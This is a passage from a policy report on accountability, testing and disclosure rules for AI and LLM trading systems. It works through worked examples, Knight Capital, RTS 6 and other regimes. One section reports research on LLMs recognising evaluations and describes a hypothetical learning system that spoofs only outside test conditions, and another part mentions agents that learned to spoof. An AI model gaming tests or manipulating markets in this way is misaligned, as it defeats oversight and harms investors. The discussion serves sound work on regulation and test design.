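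Data vendors' contracts usually exclude liability for losses caused by errors in the data, and courts have long been reluctant to impose a wider duty. In the early 1920s, New York courts dismissed a claim by a trader who had sold shares after the Dow Jones ticker misreported a Supreme Court decision. They held that the company did not owe a duty to every member of the public who read the ticker.

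A client who gives an order to a broker's algorithm normally only has to pay. But someone who connects an LLM to a personal brokerage account is the trader, and the ban on market abuse applies to them in full. RTS 6 does not apply to them because it covers investment firms, so nobody has a duty to test the program. The broker's limits may be the only compulsory check.

### Senior managers

The UK also makes individuals answer for their firm's failings. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can act against a manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, the breach fell within the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

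The regime has no separate post for AI, and the regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they did not need one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and the chief risk officer. But it thinks other managers could not avoid responsibility by blaming those two, so a head of trading would still have to answer for models on the trading desk. The regime also covers staff below senior managers. Approving the release of a trading algorithm, or a major change to one, is a "certification function", so the firm must confirm each year that whoever does it is fit for the job.

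The closest precedent is the case of Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready for a computer migration. The migration failed and locked customers out of their accounts. A head of trading who accepted an LLM vendor's word that an update was harmless could be in much the same position.

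A manager who did check is a harder case. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines one who approves an AI tool after successful tests, with safeguards, knowing that it may sometimes fail unexpectedly. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, only faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and harms them. The law firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not "personally culpable", the phrase in the FCA's guidance, but concedes that this is arguable under the present rules.

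Hall took a stricter view in his 2024 speech. He imagined two future trading agents built on deep neural networks, "Val", which looks for mispriced assets, and "Flo", which predicts what other traders will do. A firm might understand such a model only through a simplified account of it. If the model then departs from that account and causes trouble, Hall argued, "the buck stops with the manager", as it does with a human trading desk, because the manager chose that model over a simpler one.

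The two views are compatible if they concern different senses of accountability. The manager must always answer for choosing the model, but a fine depends on whether the manager took reasonable steps, and a carefully tested model can still go wrong.

Managers therefore want to know what counts as reasonable. The Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of 2026. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. Its main subjects include governance and accountability, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA then reminded firms that obligations for agentic AI stay with the business and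 its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). That reminder confirms who is accountable without defining how much care is enough.

The regime may become lighter. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements was before the House of Lords.

### Three firms and one model

At 10:00 a company worth £150 million announces a routine change of auditor. Three London trading firms use the same vendor's LLM to read announcements. The vendor updated the LLM overnight, and it now treats a change of auditor as a sign of fraud. Firm A's system sells £3.5 million of shares, firm B's sells £3 million and firm C's sells £2 million, each within its own firm's £4 million limit. Within four minutes the price drops 12%, from £10.00 to £8.80, and the exchange pauses trading. By noon the company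 has explained the change and the price is back up to £9.90.

Suppose that each £1 million of sales lowers the price by 1% of its starting level until the fall reaches 5%. Market makers then cancel half their buy orders, so each further £1 million lowers the price by 2% of its starting level. The table compares ways of measuring how many percentage points each firm contributed to the fall.

| | Fall if only this firm had sold | Fall if only the other two had sold | Reduction if this firm had not sold | Average contribution |
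|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Firm B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Firm C | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Total | 8.5 | | 17 | 12 |

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. Applied to each firm here, that test attributes a total of 17 points to the firms, although the price fell by only 12. The falls each firm would have caused alone add up to 8.5 points. The last column uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It adds the firms in every possible order and averages how much further the price falls when each one joins. The results add up to 12, so the method is a reasonable way to divide damages, but it can't show that anyone did wrong. It also attributes to the firms the 3.5 points that came from the market makers' withdrawal.

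The three firms, the market makers and the vendor, through its update, all helped cause the fall, but it is doubtful that any of them is legally liable. The firms wanted to sell, so their orders gave no false signal, and American law would also require intent or recklessness. EU and UK rules do require a firm to have effective controls to stop its systems from working in a way that "may create or contribute to a disorderly market". Because the rules say "contribute", a regulator would not have to show that one firm caused the fall alone. But a firm with good controls could still show that it complied.

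The regulator's strongest case against the firms would be that they let an untested update influence their orders. The firms may have had little choice about the update itself. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a panel drawn largely from banks and technology companies say that vendors change models at short notice and that firms have limited control. But a firm that cannot refuse or delay an update could still block the LLM from influencing trades until it has tested the new version.

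All three firms, their senior managers and the exchange answer to the FCA. Each can truthfully say that its own system stayed within its limits. The vendor probably has no duty to answer to the FCA, because supplying a general LLM does not normally require FCA authorisation and the Treasury has not designated any specialist AI developer as a critical third party.

An investor who sold 10,000 shares at £8.80 has £11,000 less than if she had waited until noon. She will probably recover nothing unless the exchange cancels the trade. English negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses. The FCA can order compensation for market abuse, and in 2017 Tesco agreed to pay about £85 million to investors who had bought at a price inflated by a misleading statement. But that power would not help her if nobody committed abuse. The trading firms could try to claim their own losses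 from the vendor, though its contract probably caps how much they can recover.

### Evidence that one firm's model caused the fall

Suppose the FCA suspects that firm A started the fall. Order records might show that A started selling at 10:00:02 and that B and C started 40 seconds later, after the price had dropped 3%. B and C may have been reacting to A, or their software may have been slower to read the announcement.

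The FCA could separate these explanations by rerunning B's system in two tests, one with the announcement and a steady price, the other with the falling price and no announcement. If the system sells only in the first test, the misreading explains its sales. If it sells only in the second, A's sales probably triggered B's, and A's part in the fall was larger than the table suggests. Some systems would sell in both. Each test would need to be run more than once, as with stress tests of LLM agents.

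It would also need to run A's system with the LLM as it was the day before, which is possible only if the vendor kept that version. If A then holds its shares, the update caused the sale. It would also be useful to compare A with firms that used other LLMs to read the same announcement. If those firms sold too, the problem was less specific to the vendor's model.

None of these tests measures what the market would have done without A's orders. To estimate that, investigators need a simulator in which market makers and other traders can respond, and the result would depend on when the simulated market makers withdraw. Changing their withdrawal point from a 5% fall to a 7% fall would lower the estimated effect of A's orders on the total fall from 7 percentage points to 5. The evidence might show that A's model played a substantial part, but it would rarely support assigning it a precise share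 of the damage.

### Is there an accountability gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Applied to trading agents, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are accountable for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. A trading agent can choose orders that no person approved or foresaw.
3. The agent cannot be accountable itself, because it owns nothing and no court can punish it.
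4. When several firms' agents trade together, the effect on the price depends on orders that no single firm sees in advance or controls.
5. So agents can move prices in ways for which nobody is accountable.

The first premise is a reasonable standard for blame, and it is close to the "reasonable steps" test for senior managers. But it is false for other kinds of accountability. Employers pay for harm that their staff cause at work even if they did not foresee or control each act, and a supervisor can demand an explanation from a firm that did everything right. The second premise is true of individual orders, but it is less often true of the general danger, because developers can now read published examples of agents that learned to spoof. Few people dispute the third premise.

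The usual view is that the firm deploying an agent is always accountable for what it does. FMSB holds that human coders, traders and managers should be accountable for what a machine does, just as they are in manual trading. AFM would leave responsibility with the people or companies that design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from an agent. That list could include nearly everyone in the chain, even the client, and it doesn't specify who should be held responsible first.

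Critics of the reply can point out that nobody could supervise an agent order by order. At 10 seconds per order, one person can approve 360 an hour, so an agent that sends 10,000 an hour would need 28 people to approve its orders. In June, Breeden said that having a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic (Seers, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). Members of the Bank of England's AI panel also thought that human involvement would come under strain as agents moved into market-facing work.

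Managers cannot read every order an AI trading agent places. That is a good objection to controlling agents by approving each order, but firms can still be held accountable for their agents, just as a bank is accountable for a trader whose orders nobody approves one by one. It is harder, however, to know what a manager should have done when they could not read the orders.

The fourth premise is much harder to answer. In one of FMSB's case studies, two dealers each use a reinforcement-learning agent to make markets in corporate bonds. Both agents react to the same signals and may withdraw their quotes together, causing a sharp price move. FMSB wants each agent to have an owner for its code and an owner for its business use, but neither dealer's owners control the other dealer's agent. AFM insists that firms remain fully accountable, but also accepts that interacting models can produce outcomes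 that no single participant can foresee or control. Hall put the manager in charge of the individual model and left the Financial Policy Committee to monitor correlation across the market.

FMSB is right that people cause the same problem. When a thousand fund managers sell in a panic, nobody holds any one of them accountable for the crash. A shared LLM differs because one mistake in it can affect many firms' orders, and because a firm that licenses a popular model can foresee that others may react the same way, even if it doesn't know who they are. The firm can also reduce its own effect on the market. If each of the three firms had limited its sales to £1.5 million, they would have sold £4.5 million in total, the price would have fallen by 4.5%, and the market makers would have stayed.

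A firm that lowered its limit alone would give up profitable trades and make little difference to the market. The gap in accountability is therefore mostly confined to joint effects and compensation, and repeating that the deploying firm is responsible does not close it.

### Named owners, vendors and insurers

If each model had a named owner, the staff who built it and the staff who use it could not pass responsibility to each other. This would mostly extend existing practice in the UK, which already has a certification function for approving algorithms. But the owner could become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control. FMSB partly guards against this by saying that owners need alerts, useful information and the means to intervene. Named owners would not resolve the three-firm case, however,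 because each firm's owner could give a satisfactory explanation.

The case for making the vendor liable is stronger there. Only the vendor could have prevented the entire fall, by testing its update on ordinary company announcements. But it may not know that customers trade on its model's output, and it might earn £50,000 from each firm while the company temporarily loses £18 million of market value. If vendors were fully liable, many would prohibit the use of their models in trading. Firms might then switch to open-weight models that they run themselves, and there may be no vendor worth suing if one of those causes harm.

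Narrower duties would be easier to justify. Regulators could require the vendor to announce updates, let customers keep the old version for a while, and store that version so that investigators can rerun it. These would cost far less than unlimited liability and would address two difficulties in the example.

Financial regulation could also reach some vendors directly. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA has indicated that some agentic products may need authorisation at launch and that others may come within regulation as they develop. Following the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, the FCA plans to review which activities it should regulate, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. A company whose agent makes investment decisions for the public is a likely candidate for direct regulation, but one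 that sells a general LLM to trading firms probably is not.

Mandatory insurance would not always compensate investors, because liability insurance pays only when the insured firm is liable. In the three-firm case it might pay nothing. Parliament avoided part of this problem for self-driving cars with a 2018 law under which the insurer pays the accident victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for trading would have to define the victims. The investor lost £11,000 by selling at £8.80, but whoever bought her shares gained the same amount. If an insurer repays every seller while the buyers keep their profits, the payments will far exceed the loss to investors as a group. Insurers would also struggle to set a premium, because serious cases are rare and one bad update could produce claims against all of a vendor's customers on the same day.

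The AFM wants supervisors to set clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale. It suggests that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a person or company as its "sponsor-of-record". If an agent creates another agent, the new one would inherit its regulatory status, so a firm could not avoid its duties by letting one agent launch others. The AFM also says that agents trading directly with each other could amount to an unlicensed trading venue under MiFID II.

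Acting early makes sense for rules of this kind. Very few firms give agents broad autonomy now, so the cost would be low, and a rule about who answers for an agent should outlast any particular technology. The proposal is weaker on joint effects, where the AFM only asks whether authorities need further powers to intervene. If supervisors knew which firms relied on the same LLM, they could cap those firms' combined sales of a share over a few minutes, at perhaps £4.5 million in the example, and divide the allowance between them. Setting the cap too low would block legitimate sales, but any cap would make the supervisor that set it accountable for the joint effect.

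## Testing and controls for trading systems that learn

A firm or manager accused of carelessness will usually point to the tests the trading system passed before release. EU and UK law prescribe many of these tests, but the tests were designed for programs that stay the same between releases. US law puts fewer duties on the trading firm and more on its broker and the exchange.

### What a firm in the EU or UK must do

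Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. RTS 6, whose full name is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), supplies the details. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, as the FCA's *MiFID RTS 6* glossary entry confirms. A firm meets the duties in roughly this order:

1. Development testing. The firm needs a written method for ensuring that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the release.
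2. A separate test environment. The firm runs these tests on systems that are cut off from live trading.
3. Conformance testing. The firm checks that the program works correctly with the exchange's system for matching orders and reads its data properly.
4. Controlled deployment. Before release, the firm limits the number of securities and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions.
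5. Order limits. Automatic filters block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and cap the number of messages. A throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee re-enables it.
6. Monitoring. The trader and an independent risk function watch the trading live, with alerts within five seconds. A separate surveillance system looks for signs of manipulation and raises alerts by the next day.
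7. A kill switch. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and must know which algorithm sent each one.
8. Annual self-assessment. The risk function writes a validation report, which internal audit checks and senior management approves.

The testing duties cover only algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. A model that recommends a purchase is exempt if a person then makes the purchase by hand. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the European Securities and Markets Authority considers trading algorithmic even when people intervene, provided that a program sets any one parameter of the order. Pure order routing does not count as algorithmic trading, so a learned model that only chooses the exchange is outside these duties.

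### What each control is for

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the loss came from an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in its order router. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight moved the counter to another part of the code in 2005 and did not retest the function.

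In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers in Knight's router and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened, orders with that flag reached the eighth server, and Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 securities from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

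| Control | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Testing after a change | Nobody retested Power Peg after the counter moved |
| Review of a release | No second technician checked the eight servers |
| Position limit | The account that collected the shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked orders that exceeded it |
| Throttle | The router could repeat an order indefinitely |
| Alerts | Staff received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
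| Kill switch | Staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading, then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those faulty too |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router within a second. By the time an alert arrived after five seconds, the positions would have grown to about $12 million.

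A kill switch that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have helped Knight less than one that also stopped its router from sending more, because its orders were trading almost as soon as they reached the market. RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. For an LLM agent, the shutdown would have to revoke its access to the brokerage account, since the agent may resend orders that are cancelled. Cancelling orders or shutting down the algorithm still leaves the firm with the shares it has already bought.

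### The American rules

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must also give its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and review its controls every year.

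The rule applied to Knight because Knight was a broker. It does not require anyone to test a trading strategy, so a hedge fund can trade through its broker with an untested reinforcement-learning system without breaking the rule, as long as the broker's filters work.

The CFTC's Electronic Trading Risk Principles, adopted in 2020, impose duties on futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, must apply its own risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC chose these principles over Regulation AT, an earlier proposal that would have required trading firms to test their algorithms.

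Neither the SEC's rule nor the CFTC's principles mention machine learning. In December 2024 CFTC staff reminded firms and exchanges in an advisory that their existing duties apply when they use AI, but added no new duties. The American approach protects quite well against a learned model that goes wrong as Knight's router did, because a limit on orders works whatever produced them. It protects much less well against a model whose individual orders all look normal.

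### A model that keeps changing

Power Peg would have failed in the same way every time it ran, so one realistic test would have exposed the fault. A test of a learning system is valid only for the version tested. If a firm retrains its model every night, Monday's test does not cover the version that trades on Tuesday.

ESMA (2026) addressed testing and touched on AI in a briefing for national supervisors on 26 February. Firms must test again after each material change or substantial update. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, this includes any change that could affect an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Read literally, this covers almost any retraining, though a firm might argue that one night's adjustment is too small to matter.

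ESMA expects firms to manage the risk that small changes add up to a material one that nobody has tested, according to the law firm Linklaters. Suppose a firm retests its model only when its average order size changes by more than 2% overnight, and retraining raises the size by 0.5% each night. After 60 nights the orders are about 35% larger (1.005⁶⁰ ≈ 1.35), and the firm has never run a new test. If it had compared each version with the last one it fully tested, it would have caught the change on the fourth night.

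An LLM agent's behaviour can change without retraining. Suppose its weights are frozen but it keeps notes on past trades, and after a bad week it writes a note to sell at the first sign of trouble. The agent will now trade differently, even though nobody has modified the software. The sensible reading of ESMA's definition would include such notes, since they alter behaviour as much as new code would. The firm would then have to test the agent together with its memory, or clear the memory regularly.

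ESMA also expects each trading strategy to be testable and distinguishable from others, as CMS explains. That is difficult for an agent with a general instruction to make money, because it may make markets in the morning and follow trends in the afternoon. The firm could restrict the agent to tested strategies, but it would lose some of the flexibility it chose an LLM for.

### Passing on past data and failing among other learners

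Firms commonly test a strategy by replaying recorded prices and calculating what it would have earned. The recorded prices can't respond to the strategy's own orders, and they don't reflect trading by systems that other firms introduced later.

Suppose a fund has trained a reinforcement-learning system to manage a £10 million holding in one company's shares. The system has learned to limit losses by selling a tenth of the original holding for each 1% that the price falls. The fund will deploy it if it loses less than £400,000 in a test that repeats the worst ten minutes of the past year, when the price fell 3%.

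In the simulated market, each £1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.2% of its starting level. The system sells £1 million for each 1% fall, so its own selling adds 0.2 percentage points to each 1% fall, and an initial fall of 3% grows to 3 / (1 − 0.2) = 3.75%. If two other funds use systems that learned the same policy from the same data, the three systems together add 0.6 percentage points to each 1% fall, and the total fall is 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5%.

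| Test | Fall in price | Fund's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded prices | 3% | £255,000 |
| Simulated market, no similar systems | 3.75% | £305,000 |
| Simulated market, two similar systems | 7.5% | £469,000 |
| The same, after the other two have learned to sell 10% faster | 8.3% | £486,000 |

In the last row, the other two systems continue to learn. Each learns to sell faster because doing so reduces its own loss, whatever the others do. When both sell 10% faster, their losses drop from £469,000 to about £451,000, but the first fund loses more and the price falls further.

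The system passes the replay but fails as soon as it trades alongside similar systems. Order limits would not help, because the system sells in ordinary amounts. The stress test in RTS 6 would not help either. It requires a firm to run its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, which tests whether the computers can cope with a busy market, but not whether the model's decisions will make the market worse.

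However, a simulator's results are only as reliable as its assumptions. If each £1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the three systems together produce a fall of 4.3% and the fund loses £337,000, so its system passes. The actual price effect is hard to estimate for a crisis, when market makers may withdraw. The fund must also guess what its rivals' systems do, because it has no access to them.

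### Models that behave differently in tests

Some LLMs can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, although recognising the test does not prove that it will act differently. A trading test with an invented company and a conveniently timed insider tip would be fairly easy to recognise.

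A reinforcement-learning system can behave differently in tests and in live trading even if it has no concept of a test. Suppose its simulator penalises suspicious cancellations, but the firm later continues training it on live profits without the penalty. If order sizes are always round numbers in the simulator but not in the real market, the system can learn to make suspicious cancellations only when order sizes are irregular. It would then pass any later test for such cancellations in the simulator.

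A firm can check the system by giving it live data while intercepting its orders, then comparing its decisions with those it made in the simulator. The market can't react to intercepted orders, so the firm also needs a small live trial, which the limits on controlled deployment already make possible. But a small trial reveals little about how the system will affect prices at full size. If the fund in the example started with a tenth of its holding, its own sales would deepen a 3% fall to only 3.06%.

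### Retesting after every update

The simplest reform would be to treat every retraining as a material change and require the full set of tests each time. This would remove the argument about which changes matter, but it would also encourage firms to retrain less often, and a model trained on last year's market can be dangerous too.

The EU's AI Act contains a useful compromise, although it does not apply to trading. A provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn can specify in advance how the system may change. Changes within those documented bounds do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment.

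A trading firm could set similar bounds, for example that the system will never sell more than £1.2 million for each 1% fall and that at least 20% of its large orders will result in trades. Automatic tests would check each new version overnight, and a version outside the bounds would not trade until it had passed the full tests. This seems the most practical way to handle continual retraining, though the tests could miss changes that nobody thought to measure.

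### Simulator tests for manipulation

Before releasing a trading system, a firm could use a simulator to look for manipulation as well as losses. The nightly checks could include the test described earlier for the bank's spoofing system. That test hides the system's large orders from other traders and checks whether they are still worth placing. Once a firm has a good simulator, repeating the test takes little extra work.

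As with Byrd's spoofing detector, though, a system trained to pass a test may still manipulate the market. A supervisor could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and running them on a sample of systems. Secret tests would be less fair to firms, which could fail without knowing the standard, so a failure would be a better reason to investigate than to impose a fine.

### Shared stress scenarios

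Neither of these reforms deals with interaction between firms. Supervisors could give every firm the same price paths and ask how much its systems would buy or sell at each point. In the example, each of the three funds would report sales of £1 million for every 1% fall. Supervisors could add these up and see that an initial 3% fall might grow to 7.5%, which none of the funds could have calculated alone.

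This would be much easier than connecting firms' agents to one simulator, because no firm would have to hand over its model. It would also be cruder, because a learned system may respond to news, the order book or other traders as well as the price, and its answers could be out of date after the next retraining. If firms knew the price paths in advance, they could also train their systems to look harmless on them. Even so, rough figures for joint selling would be useful, because separate tests provide none.

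### Independent validation

RTS 6 requires someone other than the traders to validate algorithms each year, but that person works for the same firm. Outside validators would have less reason to approve a profitable system. But they would need access to closely guarded models, and few people are qualified to do the work.

Guidance on model risk, such as the American SR 11-7 and the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, already applies to AI, as FMSB points out. Both were written for banks, so they leave open what hedge funds and specialist trading firms, which include some of the fastest traders, should do.

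FMSB also argues that explaining a complex model's reasoning has practical limits, and that firms should concentrate on monitoring its outputs and on controls outside the model. This is convincing for preventing losses like Knight's, because a validator doesn't need to understand a neural network to check that a $2 million limit works. But each of the three funds' outputs would have looked acceptable on its own, so monitoring one firm at a time would have missed the danger.

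### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has tried to describe good practice for all financial firms. It consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. Four of the 12 practices cover governance of the whole organisation and eight cover managing AI from design to use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The final version added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

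The consultation version goes further than RTS 6 in several ways. Where possible, firms set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see the results. Staff who did not design a system monitor it after release. Firms run new tests on models that update themselves and monitor them more often. They also test how agents interact with other agents, both before and after release, and a kill switch may hand control to people in stages instead of shutting everything down.

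In an FSB case study on trading, a large international bank developed a machine-learning model that it expected to outperform its existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, including on stability, and its training data were not representative of the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the release and kept the old model.

The case shows that testing can stop a firm from releasing a new model it had hopes for. But the bank was testing whether the model worked better for the bank. A system that outperformed the old one by spoofing would also have done well on that test, so firms need to test how a system makes its money as well as how it performs.

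The practices are voluntary, and the FSB says they are not an international standard. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, had asked the FSB to base them on principles and avoid prescriptive rules. Their general language makes them easy to adapt to new technology, but a firm can also adopt that language and skip the expensive tests. The practices will matter most if supervisors use them to judge whether a firm's RTS 6 methods are adequate. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) adds that the FSB did not develop them to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems.

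### Should the AI Act's duties apply to trading?

The AI Act classifies uses as high-risk mainly by their danger to health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a loan, whereas a trading system that goes wrong usually spreads smaller financial losses over many people. Trading also had its own detailed rules before the Act. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within areas the list already covers, so adding trading would probably require new legislation.

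Some of the AI Act's lighter duties can still apply. Linklaters notes that a trading system intended to interact directly with people may have to meet transparency requirements, and it advises firms to build any duties under the Act into their compliance with RTS 6.

Azzutti argues in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (2024) that the Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems are potentially better than MiFID II's requirements for algorithmic trading firms. He would use the Act's approach in trading regulation, with stricter duties for riskier systems. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl had earlier proposed rules for each stage of a system's life, before and after release, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*.

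The Act's duties could fill real gaps in RTS 6. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check that training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and RTS 6 has no equivalent rule. The bank in the FSB's case study found a problem with exactly this kind of data quality. RTS 6 also requires a record of who changed the software, when and how, but does not expressly require the firm to keep the old model. Investigators can't rerun the old model unless the firm has kept it.

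The case against copying the whole regime is also strong. Most high-risk systems on the Act's list need only an assessment by their own provider, so applying the regime to trading would not bring in an independent examiner. The Act also does not require tests of how several firms' systems interact. It covers only AI, which it distinguishes from software that follows rules written entirely by people, so it would not have covered Knight's router, which lost $460 million. Examining a cautious forecasting model more closely than Knight's router would be hard to defend.

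RTS 6 would be a better place for the missing duties on training data and stored versions, which would then apply according to how a system can affect the market. A fixed-rule program has no training data, but its old versions may still be worth keeping.

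## Disclosure to regulators, investors and the public

A regulator that wants to rerun a trading model has to identify which model placed the order and obtain a copy of that model. Investors need to know whether the AI that a fund advertises exists and does what the fund claims. Researchers, legislators and the rest of the public mostly need aggregate figures, such as the share of trading that comes from learned models.

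People often use an argument about one kind of disclosure in a dispute about another. For example, a trading firm may object to showing officials its code because of the harm rivals could do with it, but that is an argument against publishing the code. A fund's brochure may describe its use of AI accurately, but that doesn't help a regulator trace a suspicious order.

### What regulators already receive

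The part of MiFID II headed *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms* requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify both its home regulator and the regulator of any exchange where it trades as a member. The home regulator can then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests. FIA's *MiFID II*, a guide from the futures industry's trade association, lists the notification procedures of 17 national authorities.

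A firm that trades with algorithms has to notify its regulator but doesn't need permission, and the notice contains little information. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception, so nearly every active firm will have given notice. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so a regulator that wants to know which algorithms are learned models has to ask the firms.

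Identifiers on trades are more useful. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, requires the report of each completed trade to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and, in a separate field, the one responsible for execution. The execution field also covers machine-learning routers that only choose the exchange, which the testing duties in RTS 6 do not cover.

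Retraining makes the identifiers less informative. A firm must use a different one for each "set of code or trading strategy", but retraining may change only the model's weights, the numbers it learned from data. If a firm retrains every night and keeps the same identifier, a search for one year's trades would combine the decisions of about 250 versions. In its briefing, which is not binding, ESMA expects firms to timestamp, approve and record every material change, such as retraining, so an investigator could match trades to versions by date. ESMA also warns that some firms treat many activities as one strategy while others claim to have thousands, which makes it hard to link bad conduct to the strategy responsible.

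High-frequency firms must also keep time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered after the Flash Crash, tracks each order in shares and options from its origin to its execution or cancellation. It links orders to brokers and customers, but the SEC's rule does not require a code identifying the algorithm.

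The UK is reducing what firms report. The FCA's *PS26/15* (2026) will cut the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 in April 2028 and remove currency derivatives from this regime. Reporting costs the industry £493 million a year, and the FCA (2026) expects the changes to save £108 million of that. The consultation had also proposed removing some details of the people who make decisions. JD Supra's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting* describes those details as a barrier to market participation and a source of frequent errors. Cutting fields that firms often fill in wrongly is sensible, but a general policy of asking for less would make it harder to add a field naming the outside LLM behind a trade, which would help regulators detect a monoculture.

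Rules on incident reporting cover failures better than misconduct. Under DORA, an EU financial firm must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An outage at an LLM provider could qualify, but spoofing by a reinforcement-learning system would not, because the system's computers are working properly. The Market Abuse Regulation partly fills that gap by requiring firms that execute trades professionally to report suspicious orders, so a bank that discovered its own system spoofing would probably have to report itself.

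Neither regime collects reports of near misses, such as an agent repeatedly attempting trades that its order limits block. Aviation has collected such reports since 1976 and gives pilots who file them some protection from penalties. Trading firms would probably want similar protection before volunteering reports of their own.

### China's advance reports and India's two boxes

Under rules that the China Securities Regulatory Commission brought into force in October 2024, investors must report program trading in shares before they begin it. The report covers the account, the source and size of the funds, the type and main content of the strategy, the maximum order rate and the software. The rules treat an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day. High-frequency traders must also provide the location of their servers, a system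 test report and a plan for failures.

A Chinese regulator has a description of a trader's strategy before anything goes wrong, while a European one may have to ask for it afterwards. But the description can only include what the trader knows about the system. A trader can accurately report that his reinforcement-learning system makes markets without knowing that it has learned to do so by spoofing. If the system learns this after he files the report, the report is out of date, and he may not realise that he has a change to report.

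India's rules for retail investors depend on whether the algorithm's logic is disclosed. A February 2025 circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic is disclosed and replicable, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again. Exchanges give each algorithm an identifier, which appears on its orders.

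India's distinction between white-box and black-box algorithms works well for fixed rules, but a learned model can be replicable without being understandable. If a provider published an LLM's weights, full prompt and settings, a user could reproduce every decision and still be unable to predict how the model would respond to tomorrow's news. SEBI's wording might classify this model as a white box, even though the user understands it no better than a black box. As with the EU's testing rules, it is also unclear whether nightly retraining counts as a change, and so whether it triggers the duty to register again.

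### One order in the audit record

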